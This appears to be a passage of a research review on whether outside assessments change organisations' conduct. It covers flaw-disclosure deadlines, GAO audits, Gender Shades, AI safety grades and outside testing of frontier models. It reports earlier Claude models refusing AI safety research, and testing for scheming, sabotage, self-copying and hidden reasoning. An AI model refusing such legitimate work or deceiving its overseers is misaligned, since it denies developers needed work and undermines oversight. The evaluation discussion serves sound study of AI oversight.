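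Allowing for other differences is important. Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted how long flaws in a related dataset from 2001 to 2003 went without a fix. The plot did not support the popular belief that vendors fix publicly disclosed flaws sooner. One possible reason is that researchers kept the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fixed those first. If so, a simple comparison would hide the effect of disclosure, and the finding by Arora and colleagues would depend on whether their measure of severity captured everything that made a flaw urgent.

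Vendors have a financial reason to care about publication. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, 2005) compared the change in vendors' share prices when a flaw became public with the change expected from the wider market's movements. The average vendor lost about 0.6% of its value, and more if it had no fix ready. A vendor that repairs a flaw before the deadline therefore avoids part of the loss.

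### Shorter deadlines since November 2026

Project Zero replaced its disclosure rules on 13 November 2026. It now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has released a fix, and will shorten this to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives three reasons, all related to large language models. First, attackers find flaws faster and are more likely to find one while it is still secret. Second, they can turn a published fix into an attack almost at once, so the 30-day wait after a fix no longer protects anyone. Third, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, which leaves it little time to negotiate with vendors.

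For years, Project Zero and vendors had often written back and forth several times before agreeing on whether a flaw counted as fixed. The new rule makes that judgement unnecessary. It also ends the extra 30 days that vendors used to get before the details came out if they fixed a flaw on time.

Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change could expose users to attack, push vendors to prioritise the flaws it reported over more serious ones, or lead some to stop trying. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins thinks software maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". It also cites a count by the security firm VulnCheck of 100,000 flaws discovered in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security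 firm Qualys called the vendors' objection fair but said the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

All the published fix rates predate this change, so they are weak evidence of how vendors will cope with a 30-day deadline. A deadline can speed up a vendor that has been putting off a repair, but it does much less for one with too few engineers for the repairs it has already started.

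The early notices that Project Zero introduced in 2025 partly solve the problem Dye described, which is that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent company has anything to hide. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed several flaws it had reported to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Readers knew the reports existed three months before they could learn what was in them. Willis (2025), who announced the notices for Project Zero, had the more practical aim of telling phone makers that a chip maker's repair was coming, because they still have to add it to their own products. A chip maker may count as having released a fix months before it reaches the people who use its chips.

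### Reporting flaws in AI models

Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They argued that people who find flaws in general-purpose AI models often have nowhere suitable to report them, and may lose their accounts or be sued for looking. Some report a flaw to only one developer when it affects several, and others post it on social media.

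Their proposal has three parts. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format, stating which system has the flaw, how to reproduce it and whom it could harm, and would follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws, and would promise not to punish researchers who follow the rules. A shared coordination centre would pass each report to every developer it concerns, since a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may defeat another's.

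The comparison with software has limits. A software flaw is usually a specific mistake in the code, and an engineer can often check whether a repair works, whereas an AI model's tendency to give dangerous advice has no single faulty line. A developer may block the reported prompt but miss a slightly different wording, or retrain the model and cause a new problem elsewhere. Project Zero struggled to judge whether a vendor had fixed ordinary software, and this would be harder with a model whose answers vary between attempts. Developers would still know the publication deadline, but they and the people reporting problems would need to agree on what failure rate counts as a fix.

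Developers have adopted parts of the idea. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI both offered rewards of up to $25,000 to selected researchers who could find a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. These programmes give outsiders permission to test and a place to report what they find. But they cover a narrow set of flaws, the company chooses who takes part, and OpenAI's participants had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Longpre and colleagues wanted something open to many more researchers and kinds of flaw. They also can't take credit for the programmes, because Anthropic had started a similar one in 2024.

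AI developers have been more willing to set deadlines for others than for themselves. ITPro reports that on 16 November 2026 Anthropic announced it would publish serious flaws it finds in other organisations' software after 30 days instead of 90, and less serious ones after 45. Anthropic is the outside assessor in these cases. The policy sets no deadline for Anthropic to meet when an outsider reports a flaw in Claude.

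### How often agencies follow their auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. The agencies do not commission its reports and can disagree with its recommendations, but the head of each agency must tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about them. Few other assessors have tracked what happened to their advice for so long. For fiscal year 2024, GAO reported that agencies had implemented 70% of the recommendations it made four years earlier, down from about 75% in previous years and below its target of 80%.

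GAO waits four years before calculating the share of its recommendations that agencies have implemented, so the rate for 2024 covers those made in fiscal year 2020. It does this because many recommendations take years to carry out, and it has found that those still open after four years seldom get done. GAO staff examine the audited agency's evidence and decide whether to close each recommendation as implemented. The rate gives every recommendation equal weight, whether it calls for a minor correction to a form or the redesign of a benefits programme.

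The 70% rate does not measure GAO's influence, though it sounds high compared with the response to most uninvited assessments of companies. GAO shows agencies a draft before it publishes, so an agency may already have started fixing a problem by the time the recommendation appears. Auditors who want a good record can also recommend things they expect an agency to accept. There is no similar group of unaudited agencies for comparison, so nobody knows how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

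An agency may also follow a recommendation without solving the problem behind it. Suppose GAO advises an agency to write a plan for replacing its oldest computers. The agency writes the plan, GAO closes the recommendation, and the computers stay because Congress does not pay for new ones. The advice may also be wrong, and then an agency that follows it does more harm than one that refuses. GAO also reports estimates of the money its work has saved, which come closer to measuring outcomes, but GAO is assessing its own work. If an AI developer published the share of outside recommendations it had accepted, readers would face the same uncertainties.

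### Gender Shades

The best-known follow-up study of a commercial AI audit concerns *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published in 2018. They used photographs of politicians to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++. Each product classified the person in a photograph as a man or a woman.

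Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly lighter-skinned men, so a product could score well overall while failing on everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They classified each person as male or female and, using a dermatologists' scale, as lighter- or darker-skinned, then calculated each product's error rate for the four groups. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 20.8% and 34.7%, compared with less than 1% for lighter-skinned men.

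The researchers told the companies about the results before publication. IBM repeated the test, said it could confirm the problem and announced an improved product when the study came out. Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve accuracy, and in June 2018 it announced that it had greatly reduced errors. Megvii did not reply publicly at the time.

In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products with the same photographs. They also tested two products that *Gender Shades* had not covered, one from Amazon and one from a smaller company, Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

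| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

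The error rates of Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, were similar in 2018 to those of the named companies a year earlier. This suggests that the named companies improved because of the audit and not because the whole industry was getting better. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from an even worse start. Microsoft also said it had already begun work, so it is unclear how much of its improvement the audit caused.

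The companies knew what the test looked like, so they could also have improved more on these photographs than on faces in general. There is some reason to be cautious about IBM's own claims. It had announced an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on a similar set of photographs, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. Different settings may explain part of the gap, but readers would have had no reason to question IBM's figure if IBM had run the only second test.

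### Amazon's objection, and later audits

Amazon disputed the results in January 2019. Matt Wood, a senior manager in its cloud computing business, wrote that guessing a person's gender is a different task from facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person. He said the researchers had used an outdated version of the product, Rekognition, and could not judge its use by police without applying the 99% confidence threshold Amazon recommended for such work. Amazon's own test of the current version on similar photographs had produced no false matches.

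Wood was right that the tasks differ, so an error rate for one cannot be taken as the error rate for the other. Buolamwini replied that both depend on software that analyses faces, so a serious bias in one is a reason to check the other. Amazon had also been selling the version she tested, and customers could set any threshold. A weakness of Amazon's own test was its very high threshold, which reduces false matches but also misses more true ones. More than two dozen AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter that defended the study and called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police.

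Amazon did not stop until June 2020, when it announced a one-year pause that it later extended indefinitely. IBM left the facial recognition business in the same week, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police without a national law. These decisions came during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. The audits had probably given the companies' critics better arguments, but they had been public for more than a year before the companies made these decisions.

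Later testers found that bias remained in the wider industry. In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported on 189 facial recognition programs from 99 developers. When comparing two photographs, many programs were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake two different people for the same person if they were Asian or African American than if they were white, though the most accurate programs had much smaller gaps. In *Two-Face* (2022), Siddharth Jaiswal and colleagues retested commercial products and found that they had become less accurate on some tasks since an earlier audit. The products' bias against minority groups was much larger on distorted photographs.

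Raji and Buolamwini measured a real improvement, but only on one task, with clear photographs, at the companies they had named. Microsoft later withdrew the audited feature, announcing in 2022 that it would stop offering to infer people's gender from their faces.

### Features the successful cases share

The assessments that led to change tended to have named subjects, a repeatable measure, a known fix and an audience that the subjects cared about.

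| Feature | Studies that support it | Main weakness in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named subjects | *Actionable Auditing*; Project Zero's deadlines | No study compared named subjects with anonymous ones |
| Repeatable measure | *Actionable Auditing*; Sharkey and Bromley on emissions | Law schools learned to manipulate a measure that U.S. News repeated every year |
| Known fix | Chatterji and Toffel; Project Zero's deadlines | Subjects may choose the cheapest fix over the most useful one |
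| Audience that matters | Sauder and Lancaster on applicants; Telang and Wattal on investors; Chatterji and Toffel on regulated industries | The audience may care about the score and not about what it measures |

The evidence is strongest that organisations are more likely to act when they have a known fix, because Chatterji and Toffel could compare companies that had received the same kind of bad rating but differed in how much it would cost them to respond. The evidence that naming organisations makes them act is weaker than it looks. *Gender Shades* did not test Amazon's or Kairos's products, so comparing those two companies with the ones it named cannot separate the effect of publishing a company's name from the effect of telling the company what was wrong with its product.

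Researchers also tend to follow up assessments that people still talk about, which leaves out most of those that were forgotten. ProPublica's work on COMPAS is a useful exception because it was famous, yet Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, did not change its approach. ProPublica named the product and published its data, so others could repeat the analysis. But there was no known way to fix the problem. Researchers soon proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be fair to both groups under both Northpointe's definition and ProPublica's. ProPublica's audience also failed to put pressure on Northpointe. Two months after the report, Wisconsin's supreme court ruled that judges could keep using COMPAS in sentencing if they received written warnings about its limits.

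## What AI developers' documents and survey answers show

AI developers publish safety frameworks (their policies for managing severe risks) and system cards for their major models. Some also answer questionnaires from groups that grade them. Counting how many of these documents promise or cite an outside assessment gives researchers a broad view of the industry, including companies that no follow-up study has covered.

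Such counts are poor evidence that an assessment influenced a decision. A developer can promise an audit that never takes place, or cite a test that it would have ignored if the result had been bad. Citing an assessment is only the third of the five steps of adoption. Developers also write these documents, and may leave out embarrassing assessments.

### Promises in safety frameworks

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

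They also calculated that a company matching the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so a typical company could triple its score by adopting promises other companies have already made. The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median score there was 20%, while matching the best peers would give 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and only four mentioned anything like an executive in charge of risk. The newness of AI does little to excuse these omissions, because other high-risk industries worked out such arrangements long ago. It is a more reasonable explanation for low scores on risk analysis, where even the best promises combined would reach only 39%.

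Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, not what they did, so a low score does not show that a company is careless. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which also gives companies a reason to avoid firm promises. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. An assessor who finds a serious danger cannot tell from such wording what the company will do about it.

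Several companies had revised their frameworks by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five of the nine had frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their provisions for outside review differed greatly. The institute's reviewers credited Anthropic with arrangements for third parties to check whether it follows its own procedures and to review its risk reports. They found no audit mechanism at Google DeepMind and no audit or oversight body at xAI. The institute advised Meta to set up audits of its framework.

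The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to B-. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel apparently gave more weight to the framework's detail.

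The pledge to pause was the part of the framework closest to the fifth step of adoption, because under it the company could have had to stop in response to a test result. Developers can defend the change, since a company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. But under the new wording, a company might continue even after a damning assessment of its model unless its competitors stop too.

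### Grades and replies in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies whether or not they cooperate. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, and the institute averaged the results. It did not tell the experts how much weight to give each indicator. The earlier scores below come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

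| Company | Answered the 2026 survey? | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Yes | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | No | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
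| Mistral | No | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Every company graded in both editions except Meta got a lower score the second time. Some of the falls are too small to mean much. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03, to just below the C+ boundary. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C, while one passage of the Index still gives OpenAI a C+. The institute had also added one new reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, so a company could have lost marks without changing anything it did.

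The grade for risk assessment, which covers outside testing, fell from B to C+ at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The drop may be partly due to harder questions in the 2026 survey, which asked about each tester's financial and other ties to the company. The reviewers also objected that almost no developer had obtained a truly independent review of its own safety tests.

Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced for the institute that five companies had answered the December 2025 survey, more than ever before. The number was again five in 2026, although xAI dropped out. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so the scoring itself accounts for part of the link between not answering and low grades. The institute also concedes that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or keeps good ones private.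 Dye described the same problem for investors when a manager discloses nothing.

Mistral, a French company that lets users download and modify its models, disputed the test instead of the findings, telling the news agency AFP that the Index did not suit its way of developing AI, as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports. The objection is partly fair, because one indicator measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards by further training, which is very hard once they have the model on their own computers. But Mistral could publish a safety framework or a whistleblower protection policy whatever kind of model it makes, and it had published neither. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey.

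The Index lists each company's recent progress, but neither it nor the companies' survey answers attribute any of that progress to the Index's earlier grades. Meta is the most likely case of influence, since it rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller framework and a long safety report on its new model, Muse Spark. But the Future of Life Institute itself notes that Meta and four other companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in America and Europe approached, so Meta would have had to do some of this work even without the Index. There is no comparable group of ungraded developers, so the Index's effect cannot be separated from the law's.

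### Stanford's transparency scores

A team at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) grades companies only on what they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The team presents this as a decline in transparency, but part of the fall comes from changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added indicators, made several existing ones stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Under the changed indicators, a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points.

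Companies may prepare their own reports for the Stanford team to score. Seven of the 13 companies in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) did so, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The team prepared the other six reports, including Anthropic's. Anthropic did answer the Future of Life Institute's survey a few months later, so one refusal does not show that a company ignores scorecards in general.

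A developer can take part in an outside assessment and still disclose little. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* contains OpenAI's answers about its model o3. On the first 29 indicators, which cover training data and computing, OpenAI earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. It answered "Not disclosed" to most of the others, including whether any outsider had direct access to the training data. Its remaining answers were often too vague to earn a point. For example, OpenAI wrote that its data processing "includes rigorous filtering", but CRFM gave no point because OpenAI had not said what the filtering was.

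Counting the companies that "engaged" with the Transparency Index would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic because of a form that OpenAI had left mostly blank. OpenAI may, though, have good commercial reasons to keep its data sources from competitors.

### Outside testing since 2024

*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) gives a baseline for judging how much developers' use of outside testers has grown. Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what developers do about safety, pointed out that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since. Many people assumed at the time that METR routinely tested new models before release.

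He found only one recent case of a developer giving an outside evaluator access before release. Google DeepMind had shared two Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including Britain's AISI. The testers could not train the models further. They also got versions with safety training, which can hide what a model can do.

Developers reported plenty of "red-teaming", in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Stein-Perlman did not count this as outside evaluation. He wrote that a red-teamer typically spent about ten hours with a model, whereas an evaluation team brings standard tests that it has spent some 10,000 hours developing. Readers can easily miss this distinction when a system card says only that "external experts" tested the model.

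By June 2026, four developers had named outside organisations that had tested their leading models. The Future of Life Institute compiled the details from system cards and survey answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since then.

| Model | Outside testers | What they tested or advised on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Apollo Research | Deception, scheming and sabotage |
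| | SecureBio | Biology |
| | Irregular and AISI | Cybersecurity |
| | CAISI | Biology and cybersecurity |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | AISI | Cybersecurity and misaligned behaviour |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control, divided among them |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Apollo Research | Loss of control, and whether the model notices that it is being tested |
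| | Irregular | Cybersecurity |
| | Scale AI and Handshake AI | Resistance to harmful requests and jailbreaks |
| | Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design | Biosecurity |

The other five companies reported no such tests. Z.ai said that it had not commissioned any, and xAI's system card for Grok 4.1 did not specify any.

A developer that names more outside evaluators has not necessarily been examined more strictly. Meta named eight organisations and Anthropic one, but the reviewers graded Anthropic's risk assessment C+ and Meta's D+. Some of the biosecurity firms that worked with Meta helped design experiments and work out how an attack might happen, which is closer to consulting than to independent testing. AISI, by contrast, examined an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.7 and could read all of its written reasoning.

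### The terms of the tests

The survey answers say more than the system cards do about the conditions under which outsiders worked.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest access to a model | Version without safety training or filters | Version with the relevant filters off | Version without safety training or filters | Unreleased version with its reasoning visible |
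| Longest continuous access | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | Not stated | Not stated |
| Payment | Offered to all testers; some decline | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Publication | OpenAI must approve anything about an unreleased model | Google DeepMind writes a summary | Not stated | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review |
| Finished before wide use inside the company? | No | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |

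This is much more access than Stein-Perlman found in 2024, but it is still limited. Three weeks is at most 15 working days, while Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 even for their lowest access level. No company reported letting testers train a model further, which Stein-Perlman had recommended.

The timing of OpenAI's tests limits what they could influence. If a company's staff already use a model widely when outside results arrive, the results can still affect the public release but not the decision to use the model internally. This matters more as models become able to do damage from inside a company. OpenAI wrote in its survey answers that a model with strong hacking skills could plausibly sabotage the company's research or copy itself elsewhere, if it could also work alone for long periods and was inclined to do so.

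Even a well-timed test may not cover the exact model that is released. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety tests, and that its published summary did not mention them. OpenAI gave some testers early versions of GPT-5.5 as well as the final candidates. Small changes may make no difference, but an outsider who tested the earlier version cannot confirm that.

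OpenAI told the institute that it had no financial ties to METR or to the British and American government testers. It did not say the same of Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that payment never depended on the result. Such terms remove the most direct incentive to report favourable findings, but a tester who wants to be invited back may still have a reason to do so.

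Control over publication affects what readers can learn from system cards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes parts of its contracts, which require testers to get written approval before publishing results from an unreleased model. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has allowed METR, Apollo and Irregular to publish reports. It also told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what its system cards include. A count of citations in those cards therefore covers only results that passed OpenAI's review. Not every gap comes from the developer, though, because OpenAI says some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private.

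### Whether outside results affected a release

For all four models, the developers justified their risk ratings mainly by citing their own tests. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's hacking ability "High", one level below "Critical", because the model could not independently produce complete attacks on well-defended real systems. Google DeepMind explained its ratings for Gemini 3.1 Pro by comparing the model's scores with limits it had set itself. After its own evaluations gave worrying results, Meta decided that Muse Spark needed safeguards against helping with chemical and biological weapons.

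Developers cite outside findings to support their own conclusions. OpenAI concluded that it had no evidence GPT-5.5 was inclined to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. It cited its own tests and those of Apollo, which had not found that the model posed a substantially higher risk from scheming than earlier models. OpenAI does not say what it would have done if Apollo had found a substantially higher risk. In the Future of Life Institute's summaries of the four cases, no developer reports that an outside result delayed or restricted a release.

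Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 comes closest to relying on outside judgement. To support its rating on biological weapons, Anthropic quoted experts who had probed the model and found it strong at combining published research but weak at anything requiring a new approach. However, these experts were red-teamers, whom Stein-Perlman would not have counted as outside evaluators, and it is unclear from the institute's summary whether they worked for Anthropic.

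In 2025, OpenAI published an account of its outside testing that was meant to explain how the work had "shaped deployment decisions". OpenAI wrote that expert opinions were part of the overall assessment before it released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, but gave no example of a release that an outsider's finding stopped, delayed or changed.

OpenAI has described one change of practice in detail. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download, it retrained the model to help with biological or cyber attacks, to see how dangerous criminals could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this work, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. Their recommendations changed the final retraining procedure. OpenAI published a record of the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

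An itemised record like this is better evidence of adoption than a name in a system card, because readers can see what the outsiders asked for and what happened to it. It shows the fourth step, a change of practice, but not the fifth, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company would have withheld gpt-oss if the reviewers had reached a different conclusion. The practice had not spread by mid-2026. The Future of Life Institute looked for outside reviews of the developers' own safety tests on their leading models and found that none of the nine companies mentioned any.

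### When a developer rejects a test

A developer may refuse an outside test because the test is bad. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post had asked an employee of one AI company about using outside evaluators. The employee replied that they were "very slow" and that the company was far better at drawing out what its models could do. This is a second-hand remark from an unnamed person with an obvious interest, but it may well be true, since developers know their models' quirks and have more computing power than any nonprofit.

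Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model scores 60% on an outside puzzle test with a standard setup that is the same for all companies' models. It scores 97% with its developer's own method of managing context, the information available to the model as it works through a long task. An outsider who ran only the standard setup would badly underestimate what the model could do.

The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, because differences in the software around the models do not affect the scores. The other setup may be closer to what the developer's customers get. The developer has a commercial interest in the higher figure, but that figure can still be accurate, and readers can judge for themselves if the tester publishes both.

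A high score on a puzzle test is good advertising, but a high score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge may require expensive safeguards or a delay. In that case, the developer would gain from a setup that makes its model look weak. Assessors can check whether a company uses equally strong setups for the scores it advertises and the dangers it reports. If the company's own software adds 37 points on a puzzle test, an assessor should want that software switched on for the hacking test too.

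Developers also reject tests that contain errors. OpenAI endorsed SWE-bench Pro, an outside benchmark of programming tasks, but withdrew its support in July 2026 because of faults in the tasks. Programming benchmarks usually score an answer by running automatic checks on it, and a badly written check can reject a program that works. If this happens on 20 of 100 tasks, a perfect programmer scores 80%, and differences between strong models may reflect little more than luck.

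A company whose model is doing badly has the most reason to look for errors in a benchmark, and it will look first at the tasks its model failed. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. Its developer examines the 40 failures, finds ten correct answers that the benchmark rejected, and claims a true score of 70. If somebody also examined the 60 passes and found five wrong answers that the benchmark had accepted, the true score would be 65. The errors the developer reported were all real, but its correction was twice as large as it should have been.

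A test can also become too easy. Anthropic says its latest models can solve nearly all the hacking exercises it used to rely on, and the Future of Life Institute records that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of one set at the first attempt. Repeating an exercise that every new model passes is of little use, so Anthropic is looking for new measures. But a harder test will also produce a lower, less alarming score, so a developer that replaces a danger test may be suspected of trying to make its model look safer. It can avoid this suspicion by reporting both scores for a while and saying in advance what score on the new test would make it add safeguards.

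## Case reports of outside testing and review at AI developers

Developers seldom explain in their own documents what became of an outside finding. Some assessors have published longer accounts, which include the terms they accepted, the questions they asked and sometimes the developer's response. These accounts make it possible to compare cases by who wanted the assessment and paid for it, what the assessors could see and what they found, who controlled publication, and whether any later decision depended on the findings.

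### METR's early work on GPT-4

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and was renamed METR in December 2023, as METR's *Updates* records. OpenAI gave the project early access to GPT-4 as part of OpenAI's red-teaming of the model. The testers tried several early versions but could not train them further, and they never had the released version, which could handle longer inputs and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in GPT-4's system card that a reliable judgement would require the testers to test the final version and do further training themselves.

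METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, although some people had come to think of it as GPT-4's auditor. It called the work informal pilots or research collaborations. Confidentiality agreements covered all of it, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its findings would inform a decision to release a model. The companies gave METR computing credits for its research.

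METR's statement is easier to believe because METR had little to gain by playing down its own importance. OpenAI described the limits of the testing accurately, but readers still took an outsider's involvement as a sign of oversight. This suggests that outside testing can serve a symbolic purpose even when the company isn't cynical.

### The British institute's first year of testing

UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, began building its testing team in November 2023. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's first year, in which it published results on four language models and tested several others before release.

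The institute started with automated tests, which took a few days. If these gave worrying results, its staff spent a week or two probing the model by hand, and the most serious cases could take several weeks. Because developers were often about to release the model, the staff designed their experiments and drafted their reports before receiving it.

The institute wanted developers to provide a version of the model without safety training, a way to switch off other safeguards, and the ability to train the model further. It also wanted regular discussions with the developers' engineers, a guarantee that developers would not record its test questions, and enough time to report back before release.

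The institute's account is vague about what developers did with the findings. It suggests that a developer could strengthen its safeguards after learning about a particular attack, but names no developer that did so. Brundage and colleagues do report such fixes. The institute may have had more influence than its account shows, since it handles companies' secrets and tests their models with their consent.

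METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) contains a possible example of that influence. Anthropic had written that earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in the British institute's tests, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had improved significantly. METR asked for more analysis of the cause and withdrew its objection after Anthropic explained it privately. Readers still don't know whether Anthropic fixed the problem because of the institute's tests.

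### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and on the passages it planned to hide. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure:

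1. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, with the proposed redactions marked. The two sides discussed it in a shared chat channel. Anthropic later added a draft review by one of its own teams.
2. METR sent a checklist of assumptions on which its judgement would depend, such as that Anthropic had not trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one, and why.
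3. METR asked for more detail on five subjects, including whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower about the report or the documents behind it.
4. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers. METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.
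5. Anthropic revised its report, and METR revised its review.
6. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information and asked for no changes. METR published it on 28 October.

METR combined this private evidence with published test results and its own earlier measurements of Claude models.

The checklist led to the clearest change. One item concerned training that penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, which can teach the model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

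METR's account is better evidence of influence than most developers' announcements, because METR knew Anthropic's answer before and after the question. Readers have to rely on that account because METR could not publish Anthropic's answers, but Anthropic read it before publication and did not correct it.

The number of METR's objections also fell, from 23 in an earlier version of its review (six significant and 17 minor) to 12 in the published version (three significant and nine minor). Some of the 12 were new, so METR dropped more than 11 of the original 23. But METR can drop an objection because the company deleted a weak sentence, which improves the report without making the model safer.

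METR's 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 took about a month. METR received the draft on 11 February, asked for more information on over two dozen points, and sent its first review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. It marked some others as resolved by private correspondence, so readers knew that METR had objected and that Anthropic had an answer they could not see.

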